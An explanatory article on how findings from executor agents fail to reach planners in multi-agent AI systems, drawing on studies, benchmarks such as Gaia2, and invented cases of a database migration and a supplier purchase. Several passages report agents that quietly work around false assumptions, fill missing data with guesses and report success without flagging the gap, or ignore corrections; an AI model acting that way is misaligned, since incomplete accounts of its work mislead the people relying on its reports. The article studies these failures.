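# Feedback from execution to planning in agent systems, and the risk of acting on stale plans

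## Planners, executors and how a plan goes stale

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or calling another program, and receives their results. For tasks with many steps, developers often divide the work between two agents or programs, a planner and an executor. The planner writes a plan, which is an ordered set of steps for reaching the goal. The plan can be a numbered list in plain English or a graph that records which steps depend on which. The executor carries out the steps and sees each result before the planner does.

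Every plan depends on plan assumptions, which are statements about the world that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. A plan is stale when the system still follows it although at least one of these assumptions is false. Executors are often the first to encounter the false assumption because they handle the files, bookings and databases. Whether their discovery improves the plan depends on the feedback channel, a built-in way for an executor's findings to reach the planner and change the plan. Many systems have a weak feedback channel or none.

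### Why systems separate planning from execution

Developers most often give cost as the reason for separating planning from execution. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024), a post by a company that makes software for building agents, argued that a split system needs its large, expensive model only for planning and the final answer, while smaller models or plain code carry out the steps. LangChain's earlier *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023) had introduced the same design as one that needs more model calls. The two claims are compatible if they assume different executors, since a language-model agent adds calls and ordinary code removes them.

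*KAIJU* (2026) describes a system of this kind and gives figures for part of the saving. Its planner receives a one-line description of each tool, which takes about 30 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) instead of about 200 for a full specification. The paper reports this as an 85% cut in planner input. The system also saves money by using the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini in the later stages to review the evidence that the tools returned, but this means that the weaker model checks the results for anything odd.

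Some models also seem to plan better than they act, or the reverse. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested three models in both roles on 158 hard web-browsing tasks, and pairs of different models generally beat one model doing both jobs.

A model's context window also limits how much text it can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, sends helpers to search a large codebase in parallel in the background. Each helper works in its own context window and returns only distilled findings, so the main agent can stay focused on the main task.

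A written plan is also easier to inspect. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) point out in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* that a person or a checking program can review the whole sequence of steps before anything runs, which matters in fields such as finance where someone will audit the result. The fixed sequence also improves security because the planner commits to it before the system reads any untrusted text.

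Splitting planning from execution isn't right for every task. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use several agents where a single one would perform better. The split also always makes feedback less direct. A single agent keeps its intentions and results in the same running text, so it sees each result directly before deciding what to do next, though it may still ignore a strange one. When the work is divided, the executor sees the results first, and the planner learns of a surprise only if the executor reports it and something calls the planner again before the remaining steps run.

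### A database move

An invented case shows how this goes wrong. A company wants to move its customer records to a new database table. The planner looks through the configuration files, finds two programs that use the old table, and writes a plan:

1. Copy the table.
2. Switch billing to the copy.
3. Switch the support tool to the copy.
4. Delete the old table.

The executor on step 2 switches billing over and, while checking its work, finds a nightly report that still reads the old table. The report would now miss new billing entries, so the executor adds a small script that copies them back into the old table, confirms that the report runs, and returns "done". The planner marks step 2 as complete. Another executor switches the support tool. A third deletes the old table, and the report fails that night.

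The plan wrongly assumed that only billing and the support tool read the old table. Only step 4 depended on that assumption, so everything looked fine until then. The executor on step 2 had found that the assumption was false, but neither the planner nor the executor that ran the deletion had this information. With it, the planner could have added a step for the report or held back the deletion.

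The planner did receive a message in this case, and "Done" was accurate, since step 2 was to run billing on the copy and billing did run there. But a status message like this covers only the step and gives no information about the rest of the plan, so it is not a feedback channel.

### Open loop, local correction, closed loop

Agents differ in how much they can change in response to a surprise. *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) sorts language-model agents by what they do with feedback from the environment. In its notation, an agent starts with a goal *g* and a first observation *o*₁, and produces an initial plan *P*₀. By step *t* it has a record *c*ₜ of what it has done and seen.

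In open-loop execution, the agent derives *P*₀ from *g* and *o*₁ and runs it without changing it in response to *c*ₜ. In local correction, which Sun and colleagues call "implicit closed-loop", the agent uses *g*, *c*ₜ and *P*₀ to choose a better action for the current step but leaves the plan unchanged (*P*ₜ = *P*₀). In closed-loop execution, which they call "explicit closed-loop", the agent computes a new plan *P*ₜ from *g*, *c*ₜ and the previous plan *P*ₜ₋₁, so it can change any remaining step.

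The database move is a case of local correction. An open-loop executor would have switched billing and left the report incomplete. A closed-loop system would have sent the finding back, and the planner would have put "switch the nightly report" before the deletion. Local correction is a sensible middle course for a mistyped file name, but here it did some harm of its own by hiding the symptom. If the report had come out incomplete, somebody might have asked why before step 4 ran.

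*AdaPlanner* itself uses feedback from execution to revise its plans. In one example from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the agent has to put clean lettuce on the dining table. The plan is a short program in which each subgoal ends with a test of whether it has succeeded. When the agent tries to clean the lettuce without standing at a sink, the step fails. The system then gives the model an error message with the agent's location, the object it is holding and its last three interactions. The model rewrites the plan so that the agent walks to a sink first, and execution resumes from step 3. This is easier than the database case because the same model plans and revises, so no finding has to pass from one agent to another.

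Two older designs fit the scheme less neatly. *ReAct* (2022) lets a model write out its reasoning between actions, in a loop of thought, action and observation. Sun and colleagues class it as local correction with a fixed plan. That is debatable, because a ReAct agent, as Del Rosario and colleagues describe it, plans one step at a time and so has little in the way of a long plan to hold fixed. In a plan-and-execute agent, as LangChain built it, a planner writes all the steps, executors carry them out, and the planner then decides whether to answer or make a follow-up plan. This design includes replanning but still runs each plan open-loop from start to finish, so in the database move the planner would reconsider only after the table was gone.

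*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats ReWOO as a starting point for separating planners from workers. ReWOO's plans contain variables that carry results from one step to later ones. In LangChain's example, one step looks up which teams are in the Super Bowl, and the next looks up the quarterback of whichever team the search returned. Results can only enter the plan through variables the planner has already defined, so there is no place for information it didn't anticipate, such as a nightly report that it had no record of.

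### How systems are laid out in 2026

Agent systems now usually use an orchestrator with sub-agents. The orchestrator is a planner that hands out tasks while the work runs. Each sub-agent is an executor that the orchestrator creates for one task, with a separate context. A sub-agent's harness is the subgoal, context, tools and step budget it is given. Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and sub-agents for most uses. *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* (2026), one developer's account, describes designs converging on a similar arrangement, with a planning agent, an execution agent, and short-lived task agents that either of them can launch.

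An orchestrator can change its mind between tasks, so in principle the loop is closed. In practice a lot depends on what comes back. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the Claude Code documentation, a sub-agent returns only a summary to the conversation that called it. Schmid (2026), in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, set out four arrangements in current use:

- The main agent calls a sub-agent much as a program calls a function: a task goes in and one result comes out. It cannot check progress or send a correction, and if the sub-agent has misunderstood the task, the main agent finds out when the result arrives.
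- The main agent starts several sub-agents at once and collects their results later, again with no way to redirect them midway.
- The sub-agents stay alive, and the main agent exchanges messages with them over many turns.
- The sub-agents form a team and message one another directly. The main agent sees only what they choose to report.

Schmid advises starting with the function call and thinks most uses never need anything else. If he is right, the most common way of returning results to the planner is also the one that carries the least information. The planner doesn't automatically learn more when agents exchange more messages, because most of what agents in a team learn stays in their own conversations.

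*Async multi-agent orchestration* (Chen, 2026), a worked example that Anthropic publishes for developers, lets helper agents send messages to the lead agent while both are still working. Any waiting messages are attached to the result of the lead's next action. The helpers have no real task, and only sleep for a few seconds and report that they have done so. The example therefore shows that a finding could reach the lead in time, but not whether the lead would change its plan in response.

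The largest system among these accounts had trouble at this point. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes an experiment at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and hundreds of workers carried them out without having to "worry about the big picture". At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Willison (2026), in a blog entry of the same title, compared this setup to Claude Code's sub-agents.

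Cursor's agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Dividing the roles clearly helped, since an earlier version without the division had stalled, with agents avoiding the difficult tasks. But Lin listed improvements the system still needed, including having planners wake up when their tasks complete to plan the next step. He added that the system needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision.

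### Four causes of staleness

Some failures in systems with separate planners and executors don't involve a stale plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes agents that depart from their plan from agents that faithfully execute a plan poorly suited to the task. Giving each type of plan an executor built for it raised success on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. This large gain suggests that many failures occur in execution, where the plan's assumptions may all be sound. When an assumption does fail, the cause determines who could have noticed.

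Sometimes the assumption was false from the start. The nightly report existed before the planner began, and a more thorough search would have found it. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, explain why a planner tends to miss such things. They study a travel planner that works with a coarse model of the trip (places and modes of transport) and hands each booking to a language-model agent. The booking agent may see details that the model omits, such as the total budget or the hotel's check-in time. As a result, an agent can successfully execute an action that violates the plan's requirements. Retrying deals with a booking that fails outright, but a booking made for the wrong time raises no error, so the system has to compare it with the plan.

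An assumption that was true when the planner relied on it can also become false because of outside events. A flight with seats on Monday may have none on Tuesday. To the executor this looks the same as a flight that never existed, but the remedy differs. More research before planning would have caught the nightly report, but to catch a seat that somebody else bought an hour later, the system has to check again while the plan is running.

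Third, another agent in the same system may have changed the world. Anthropic notes that when several agents work on one codebase, two of them may unknowingly edit the same file or make incompatible changes. In the database move, a second agent tidying table names might rename the copy just before step 2. This becomes more likely with more of the parallel work that motivated the split. It is also the most avoidable of the four causes, at least in theory, because the system made the change and could have recorded it.

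Finally, the goal may change even though the world does not. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a planner that stores a plan to ship an order, which the customer then cancels. Another agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, and ships the order anyway. Inspecting the warehouse would not have revealed the problem, because the false assumption was about what the customer wanted. The agent could learn that only from the customer or whoever recorded the cancellation.

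The executor in this example already has the new information. Chen and colleagues ran 30 workflows in which nothing checked the plan before the executor acted. Only 3 executors held an out-of-date copy of the requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on the original version. In 15 runs, the executor held the revised requirement and still took the wrong action from the old plan. The study used one model family, and the researchers defined their measure of staleness after looking at these runs, so they treat the result as motivation for their later tests. It still shows that an executor can receive a new fact while the plan it follows remains out of date.

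Their definition of staleness is also narrower than the one above. They compare the version of each input that the planner used with the current version. This catches the cancelled order but would miss the nightly report, because no record that the planner had relied on changed.

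## Why discoveries fail to reach the planner

A finding can get lost at five points between the executor that makes it and the plan it should change. A hypothetical purchase illustrates all five. A manufacturer wants two suppliers for the same valve, so that production can continue if one fails. The orchestrator plans to collect prices and delivery times from four candidates, choose the best two and send each a contract. It creates one sub-agent per candidate. The sub-agent researching a supplier called Birch finds a notice that Alder, another of the four, bought Birch in the spring and moved its production into Alder's own factory.

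The plan assumes that any two candidates are independent. That assumption is false, and only one sub-agent has seen the evidence.

### The orchestrator is waiting

In the simplest arrangement, synchronous dispatch, the orchestrator starts a set of sub-agents and waits until all of them have finished. A language model produces text only when a program calls it, and nothing calls the orchestrator during the wait, so it cannot process a message from a sub-agent until the wait ends. If the Birch sub-agent finds the notice after one minute and the slowest of the four takes twenty minutes, the orchestrator receives the news of the takeover after twenty minutes.

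Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product whose lead agent, as of June 2025, could not steer its sub-agents while they ran. The sub-agents also could not coordinate with one another, and one slow search could hold up the whole system.

The lead agent still receives the finding, but only after the whole set of sub-agents has finished. It then reviews the results and can change its strategy or create more sub-agents. These sub-agents mostly search and read, so the delay mainly wastes work. The waste can still be large, because Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. The delay is more serious when other executors are signing contracts.

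Anthropic accepted these limits because waiting makes coordination simpler. If the agents all ran at once, developers would have to combine results that arrive at different times, keep the agents' understanding of the work consistent and stop errors from spreading. The company's early agents had also distracted each other with excessive updates.

Practice has since partly changed. In Claude Code, the main agent keeps working while results from background helpers "stream back", as Anthropic put it in April 2026. Sending a message in the middle of a task still requires an extra mechanism. Claude Code is also a separate product from the research system, so this change doesn't establish that the research system has changed.

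Developers keep returning to the simple design because it suits how agents work together. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined input and output, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers.

### The summary leaves it out

Suppose the Birch sub-agent reads dozens of pages and reports back in a few lines. Anthropic's developers intended this. In their account of the research system, they call compression the essence of search and describe sub-agents as filters that pass on only the most important material. An orchestrator could hardly work without this filtering. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined agent systems in which the record of one run averaged more than 15,000 lines.

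The sub-agent uses its task to decide what is important enough to report. It was asked to find a price and a delivery time, so it keeps only those. A fixed output format makes the problem worse. Anthropic advises orchestrators to specify one for each sub-agent, which makes results easier to combine, but a format with fields only for price and delivery time has no place to report a change of ownership.

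The finding may also have to reach another sub-agent through the orchestrator, which Anthropic's April 2026 guide describes as an information bottleneck. In the guide's example, one sub-agent reviews code for security and another reviews its architecture. If the security sub-agent finds a flaw in how users log in, that may change the architecture analysis. The two sub-agents cannot talk to each other, so the orchestrator has to see the connection and pass the finding on. After several such hand-offs, critical details are often "lost or summarized away".

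Anthropic offers this as practical experience and gives no measurements, but arithmetic makes it plausible. If each summary independently had an 80% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would survive three summaries about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The real chance surely varies a lot. A sub-agent will probably keep a fact that bears directly on its own task and drop one that matters only to someone else's, and a fact that should change the plan is often the second kind.

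A finding can reach the planner intact and still be lost later. Anthropic's research system truncates the lead agent's context when it grows beyond 200,000 tokens, so it saves the lead's plan to a separate memory. If a warning about the plan appeared only in the truncated part, the lead would continue with the plan and have no record of the warning.

### The executor has the task but not the reason

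The Birch sub-agent might have mentioned the takeover if it had known why the manufacturer wanted two suppliers. Its instruction, "Find Birch's price and delivery time", didn't mention that the suppliers had to be independent, so the notice looked like ordinary company news.

Even a planner that follows Anthropic's advice on delegation can easily miss what a sub-agent discovers. Anthropic recommends giving each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. It learned this from vague instructions such as a request to research "the semiconductor shortage", which led one sub-agent to explore the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The recommended list would have prevented that, but it has no separate entry for the task's purpose or the later steps that depend on its result. Clear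 boundaries can also discourage reporting, since a sub-agent told to research only prices has a reason to leave out what it learns about ownership.

There is some evidence that the wording of a task strongly affects what agents communicate. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, with recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had private documents and tools, and none could complete the task alone. The agents could look up their peers in a directory, but whether they contacted anyone depended mainly on whether the task named the documents that a peer held. When the task didn't mention these documents, the agents often contacted nobody. One explained that it was "treating the available records as the drafting basis".

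Delegated sub-tasks also frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened a constraint in the original instructions, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. An executor that never received a constraint cannot notice when a finding violates it.

These agents worked for different people or organizations, some with opposed interests, so they are only loosely comparable to one company's planner and executors. The closest match is the legal scenarios, where a lead agent and two to four specialists prepared a shared piece of work. Shekkizhar and colleagues also varied whether the task pointed to the missing documents, which is different from explaining the task's purpose. Executors would plausibly report more if they knew the reasons for their tasks, but this is a guess.

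### The executor gets around the obstacle

Birch no longer publishes a delivery time, because it no longer has a factory. The sub-agent looks for a substitute, finds Alder's delivery time, enters it in the form and reports success. In the database move, an executor hid a false assumption in the same way when it patched the nightly report.

The sub-agent did not lie, and its figure may well be right, since Birch's valves now come from Alder's factory. But by filling in the missing delivery time, it removed the only visible sign that something had happened to Birch. The orchestrator receives four complete forms, so nothing prompts it to check.

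Shekkizhar and colleagues observed that some agents were asked to analyze a document they did not have. A few of them reported the problem clearly, including one that said it did not have the contract and that the file was probably on the other agent's machine. Others filled the gap with assumptions from their own instructions and returned the work without mentioning the gap. Such a reply looks like a normal answer to whoever receives it.

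Developers have good reasons to want executors that solve problems on their own instead of reporting every slow web page to the orchestrator. Anthropic reported that telling an agent that a tool is failing and letting it adapt "works surprisingly well". But an executor that works around a slow web page without reporting it may do the same when it finds that a supplier has no factory, which does affect the plan.

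Better models may make this loss more common. According to Anthropic's August 2026 study, capable models can work for longer partly because they resolve more blockers independently. News of those blockers may never reach the planner, even though some would have been useful warnings.

Checking the finished work also won't reliably reveal what happened. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, the overall score rewarded an agent for completing the task but did not reflect failures of coordination and checking. The four forms would pass a test for complete and accurate figures.

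### The planner receives the finding and carries on

Now suppose the sub-agent does report that Alder owns Birch and makes its valves. The orchestrator reads this, compares the four prices, and sends contracts to Alder and Birch.

Sometimes the planner doesn't wait for the message. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents routinely submitted their final work before the peers they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. In other runs, the reply came, but lead agents kept asking the same peer for something it had already called unavailable. Agents that noticed a contradiction often did nothing about it. A fact could also appear in a message without ever reaching the matching entry in either agent's records.

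This resembles the cancelled-order case, where executors had the customer's revised requirement but still followed the old plan. Replanning triggers can fail in the same way, because a trigger that only delivers information doesn't ensure that the agent acts on it.

Anthropic's August study includes an experiment on a related problem, which psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as in a hiring, investment or property decision. The facts that all four agents held supported the wrong option. Individual agents also held private facts that, combined with the shared ones, were enough to identify the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the better option won a majority.

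Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups built on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. When a single agent held all the facts, accuracy was close to 100%. The models could therefore work out the right answer from the evidence, but most of the groups failed to bring the evidence together. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option three or four votes in 5 cases out of 16, or 31% of the time. Groups built on most of the models did about that badly or worse after a full discussion.

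The vote counts don't show whether an agent kept its fact to itself or shared it and failed to persuade the others. Anthropic compares the result with research on human groups, where people either never mention what only they know or stop pressing it once the others agree. The first would be a failure to report, and the second a failure to act on the report.

The agents in this experiment were peers who voted, so the result applies to planners and executors only by analogy. The analogy may be too pessimistic, because an orchestrator can change the plan after one report, without a majority. It may also be too optimistic, because those agents could make their case in a discussion, while a sub-agent often can send only a single summary.

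Larger groups seem to make it harder for a lone dissenting agent to prevail. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of three, five or seven agents debate questions in fields such as medicine and finance. Groups of three overrode a correct minority in 11.4% of debates, and groups of seven did so in 17.7%. Cases in which a correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority fell from 7.9% to 2.5%. An orchestrator with seven sub-agents may face a similar problem when it reads one surprising report alongside six that fit the plan, although it doesn't hold a vote.

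A planner shouldn't accept every report as true either. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked a peer's factual claim against a source. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, though it could have fetched pages through its command line. If no one checks a false report like this, the whole team can accept it and stop trying. In the valve purchase, a sub-agent could similarly misread the notice and lead the orchestrator to drop a good supplier.

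Anthropic also tested an agent that made decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, without warning the agent that any source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Simply making models more trusting or more suspicious would improve their results in one of these two experiments and worsen them in the other. A planner needs to tell which surprising reports justify changing the plan, usually by checking them.

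### How often findings get lost

Two studies that categorized and counted failures in multi-agent systems found few cases of agents withholding information. These low counts are weak evidence that findings usually get through, because of how the researchers built and labelled their collections.

Cemri and colleagues listed 14 types of failure. In the April 2025 version of their paper, they studied seven agent systems, and human annotators read more than 150 records of runs from five of them. To test the definitions, three annotators independently labelled 15 records. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had reached only 0.24 on their first attempt, and rewrote the definitions until they agreed. An automatic labeller they then built on OpenAI's o1 model agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.77.

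The team later enlarged the collection to about 1,600 records. Meiklejohn (2026) gives the figures for the larger set in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*. He writes that human experts annotated every record, but the researchers built their automatic labeller for work on this scale, so it probably assigned most of the labels.

Only two of the 14 categories come close to measuring how often an executor's finding is lost. Meiklejohn gives 0.85% for information withholding, which *LumiMAS* (2025), a paper on monitoring agent systems, defines as a failure to share critical data across agents. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9%. Both categories also include failures in the other direction, such as an orchestrator withholding a constraint from its instructions or an executor ignoring the instructions it receives.

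Other categories in the same group cover different problems, though they sound relevant. Failure to ask for clarification (6.8%) applies to executors that start work without knowing enough and don't ask. A mismatch between reasoning and action (13.2%) is an inconsistency within one agent. It may include a planner that understands a report and ignores it, but it also covers many other cases.

In the April 2025 version, the percentages for the three main groups are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs, since they add up to 100%. The later figures seem to work the same way. If runs usually contain several failures, a category that makes up 0.85% of failures could affect more than 0.85% of runs.

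The models are also old. Cemri and colleagues reported failure rates of 41% to 87% for six of the systems, which ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, both from 2024. Only some of the systems had a central planner or supervisor. MetaGPT, for instance, instead imitates an assembly line in a software company.

Pitre and colleagues ran a larger and newer set of 7,300 debates, of which 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They analyzed the 3,211 wrong ones that had lasted more than one round. The agents were open-weight models with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, summarized each failure and did most of the labelling. One debate could receive several labels, so the shares below don't add up to 100%.

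| Category | Failed debates | Share of 3,211 | Relation to a lost finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor information sharing | 29 | 0.9% | An agent held relevant information and did not communicate it clearly. This is the nearest match to an unreported finding. |
| Tool or evidence result ignored or not shared | 300 | 9.3% | The label mixes results that an agent kept to itself with results that the others disregarded. |
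| Corrective signal ignored | 494 | 15.4% | A correction, test result or warning appeared and the agents did not use it. |
| Failed aggregation or final selection | 219 | 6.8% | The last step produced a wrong answer although the agents had given usable signals. This is the nearest match to a planner that overlooks a report. |

On these figures, agents ignored a correction about 17 times as often as they failed to share information. But the design of the debates almost guaranteed such a gap, because from the second round on, the system showed every agent the others' previous answers, explanations and confidence scores. An agent therefore had little opportunity to withhold anything except a tool result. A sub-agent that returns one summary has much more opportunity to leave out information.

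*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applied the categories of Cemri and colleagues to agents that can consult a stronger model, warns that several of the failures can occur only where agents communicate, so a comparison between systems must account for how much they communicate. Ignored input was common on a test of software repairs when the agent did not decide for itself when to consult the stronger model. That input was advice to the agent doing the work, whereas an executor's finding goes in the opposite direction, to the planner.

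The labels are least certain where findings go unreported. Human annotators checked 200 of the failed debates for Pitre and colleagues, and the automatic labels matched theirs well overall, with a score of 0.84 out of 1 for the detailed categories. But with only 29 cases of poor information sharing in 3,211, a random sample of 200 would contain about two, too few to tell us much about the accuracy of that label. The label is also hard to assign, because the reader must notice a fact that an agent passed over and see why it would have mattered. A labeller who doesn't know why the manufacturer wants two suppliers could read the whole Birch record and find nothing wrong.

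The evidence is stronger on what happens after a correction arrives. Pitre and colleagues compared the failed debates with 500 that ended correctly. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Agents kept to a wrong reading of the problem after a correction in 60% of the failed debates but only 8% of the successful ones. Part of that gap may come from the labelling, since the model that labelled the successful debates wasn't given their outcomes, while the failed ones were labelled using a procedure that presupposed failure. The researchers therefore rely only on large differences, and this was the largest they found.

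## What happens when agents act on stale plans

Suppose the manufacturer's orchestrator has signed contracts with both Alder and Birch. Nothing goes wrong at first, because both suppliers deliver their valves on time. The mistake becomes expensive only when Alder's factory stops, and the cost depends on what the system did in the meantime.

The mildest harm from a stale plan is wasted work. If a sub-agent spends another twenty minutes comparing Birch's delivery terms after the takeover is known, those tokens are wasted, but nobody has to undo anything. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when an orchestrator sets a sub-agent's task at the start and doesn't update it. The sub-agent can keep pursuing an outdated subgoal until it finishes or runs out of steps, and its errors may then spread to the rest of the task.

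Errors are harder to fix once later steps build on them. If two suppliers appear to be secured, one agent might cut the stock of spare valves, and another might promise customers delivery dates that leave no room for a shortage. Both agents act correctly on the information they have. By the time someone notices the takeover, fixing the plan means replacing Birch and also working out which later decisions relied on having two independent suppliers, which is hard if the plan doesn't record what depends on what.

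The most serious harm comes from taking an irreversible action after the reason for it no longer holds. For example, an agent may ship an order that the customer has already cancelled. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, since a company may be able to recall the parcel or restore a deleted table from a backup. But information that arrives after the action can only help with the repair, so some systems recheck a plan's assumptions just before acting.

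### Why longer plans are riskier

Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 2% chance of invalidating the rest of the plan. A 10-step plan then has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of staying valid to the end, and a 50-step plan has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰). A plan of 35 or more steps will probably go stale before it ends.

The amount of work done on a stale plan grows even faster, because a long plan also has more steps left when something changes. If nobody corrects the plan, an average of about 0.9 steps run after the change in the 10-step plan and about 18 in the 50-step plan, which is about 21 times as many.

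This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally risky, which is rarely true of real plans. One event can falsify several assumptions at once, and some environments change much less than others. If half of all plans face no risk and the other half face a 4% risk per step, the average risk is still 2%, but about 56% of 50-step plans survive instead of 36%. The calculation also leaves out assumptions that were false from the start, such as the one about the nightly report. Elapsed time can matter more than the number of steps, since other people book seats on a flight at the same rate whether an agent takes two steps in an hour or two hundred.

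Longer tasks also delay the correction. Feng and colleagues derive a bound for orchestrators that can step in only when a sub-agent finishes. If a sub-agent runs for at least *H* steps and the change is equally likely to come at any point, the chance that the orchestrator can respond within δ steps is at most δ/*H*. For example, if sub-agents run for 50 steps and the orchestrator has five steps to stop a deletion, it will be in time in at most 10% of cases.

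### Gaia2, where the environment changes during the task

Many tests of agents can't measure these effects, because they pause the environment while the agent works. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a test from Meta in which the environment keeps changing. It simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, calendar, shopping and cabs, and gives the agent 101 tools for using them. People wrote 800 scenarios for it, and the researchers made another 320 by altering some of these.

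*ARE* (2025), Meta's original paper on the test and its software, explains how the changes happen. The events in a scenario form a graph, and each event occurs only after every event it depends on. It can be scheduled for a set time, for a set time after another event, or for when some condition holds. For example, a friend's reply can arrive a minute after the agent writes to her. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so more may have changed by the time a slow model acts. New emails, messages and calendar events wait in a queue, and the software adds them to the agent's context before its next step.

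Faulty delivery of these events probably doesn't explain low scores. *SCLATE* (2026) ran 50 of the scenarios on both the original system and its own alternative scheduler. Every scheduled event arrived within two seconds of its set time.

Two groups of scenarios are most relevant to stale plans. Adaptability scenarios require the agent to respond to events that its own actions set off. In one, the user is going to view a property with a friend. If the friend replies with a different property or time, the agent has to change the listing and reschedule the viewing. Time scenarios, which last up to five minutes, add deadlines. In one, the agent asks colleagues who is supposed to order a cab and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

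To score the agent, the software compares every action that changes something with a list of correct actions, while the agent may read freely. An agent that puts the viewing in the wrong place and then corrects itself fails the scenario. A test that checked only the final calendar would let it pass, though in real life the friend might already have received the wrong invitation.

Froger and colleagues ran each scenario three times. The table shows four of the models and the percentage of scenarios each solved. Execution scenarios require the agent to make many changes in the right order, and Search scenarios require it to gather facts from several apps.

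| Model | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 17.5 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 24.0 | 0.8 |

All four did worse on Adaptability than on Execution. The need to change course probably accounts for some of that gap, but the tasks also differ in other ways, so it's hard to tell how much.

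GPT-5's score on the Time scenarios rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%, when the time they spent generating text was not counted. This means that in about a third of the scenarios, GPT-5 could work out what to do but did it too late. With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 solved 5.2% of the Time scenarios with generation time counted, but it did worse on every other part of the test. Longer reasoning improved its plans but also gave them more time to go out of date.

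Gaia2 is easier than the database move in one important way. In the property example, the user tells the agent what to do if the friend suggests something else, so the agent knows which assumption to watch, and the news appears in its context automatically. In the database move, nobody had told the executor to look out for a nightly report. The same models would probably do worse with a change that nobody had mentioned.

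One group of scenarios more closely resembles the division between planner and executor. It replaces the apps with agents, so the main agent has to delegate each task and wait for a report. GPT-5 solved 17.9% of these scenarios, compared with an average of 48% across the five groups in which it used the apps itself. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell less, from 38% to 27.9%. The delegated scenarios are altered versions of a sample from those five groups, so the comparison is only approximate. Delegation also adds delays and misunderstandings that are unrelated to stale plans.

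### Newer scores on Gaia2

Gaia2 has few public results from later models. In June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still had GPT-5 in first place, with 42.1% overall, and its latest entry was from September 2025.

The newest scores come from Feng and colleagues (October 2026), who tested DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3 Flash on 32 tasks from each of four groups. Working alone in a ReAct loop, the models solved 22% to 38% of the Adaptability tasks and 22% to 28% of the Time tasks. The Time scores are far above those of 2025, but the comparison isn't a reliable measure of progress, because a single task is worth about three percentage points, the sample of tasks is different, and these aren't the strongest models available.

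The study is more useful for comparing ways of organizing the same models. AutoAgents, which sets the agents' roles and workflow before execution begins, solved none of the Adaptability tasks, where requirements change after work has started, with any of the three models. With DeepSeek-V3.2 it scored slightly higher than the single agent on Search, at 59% against 56%, so its failure on Adaptability wasn't simply a sign of a weak system.

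Letting the orchestrator change course between tasks helped less than one might expect. AOrchestra, which allows this, solved between 19% and 25% of the Adaptability tasks, beating the single agent with one model and losing to it with the other two. With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra beat the single agent by 76% to 69% on GAIA, an older test based on web research, but lost by 40% to 47% on Gaia2. Dividing the work helped with research but hurt in the faster-changing environment of Gaia2, perhaps because the orchestrator had to wait for its sub-agents.

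These comparisons come from researchers promoting their own system, in which sub-agents can message the orchestrator mid-task. That system solved between 31% and 47% of the Adaptability tasks. The researchers also ran the rival systems themselves, and those systems' developers might have got better results.

### Teams that report at every step

A plan may stay the same even when agents report more often. *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) studied teams of up to 50 agents controlling firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters in a simulated wildfire. The fire spreads according to wind, slope and vegetation, so a scout's report can be out of date before the crews arrive. Some missions also include a sudden change, such as a second fire or the failure of a helicopter carrying people.

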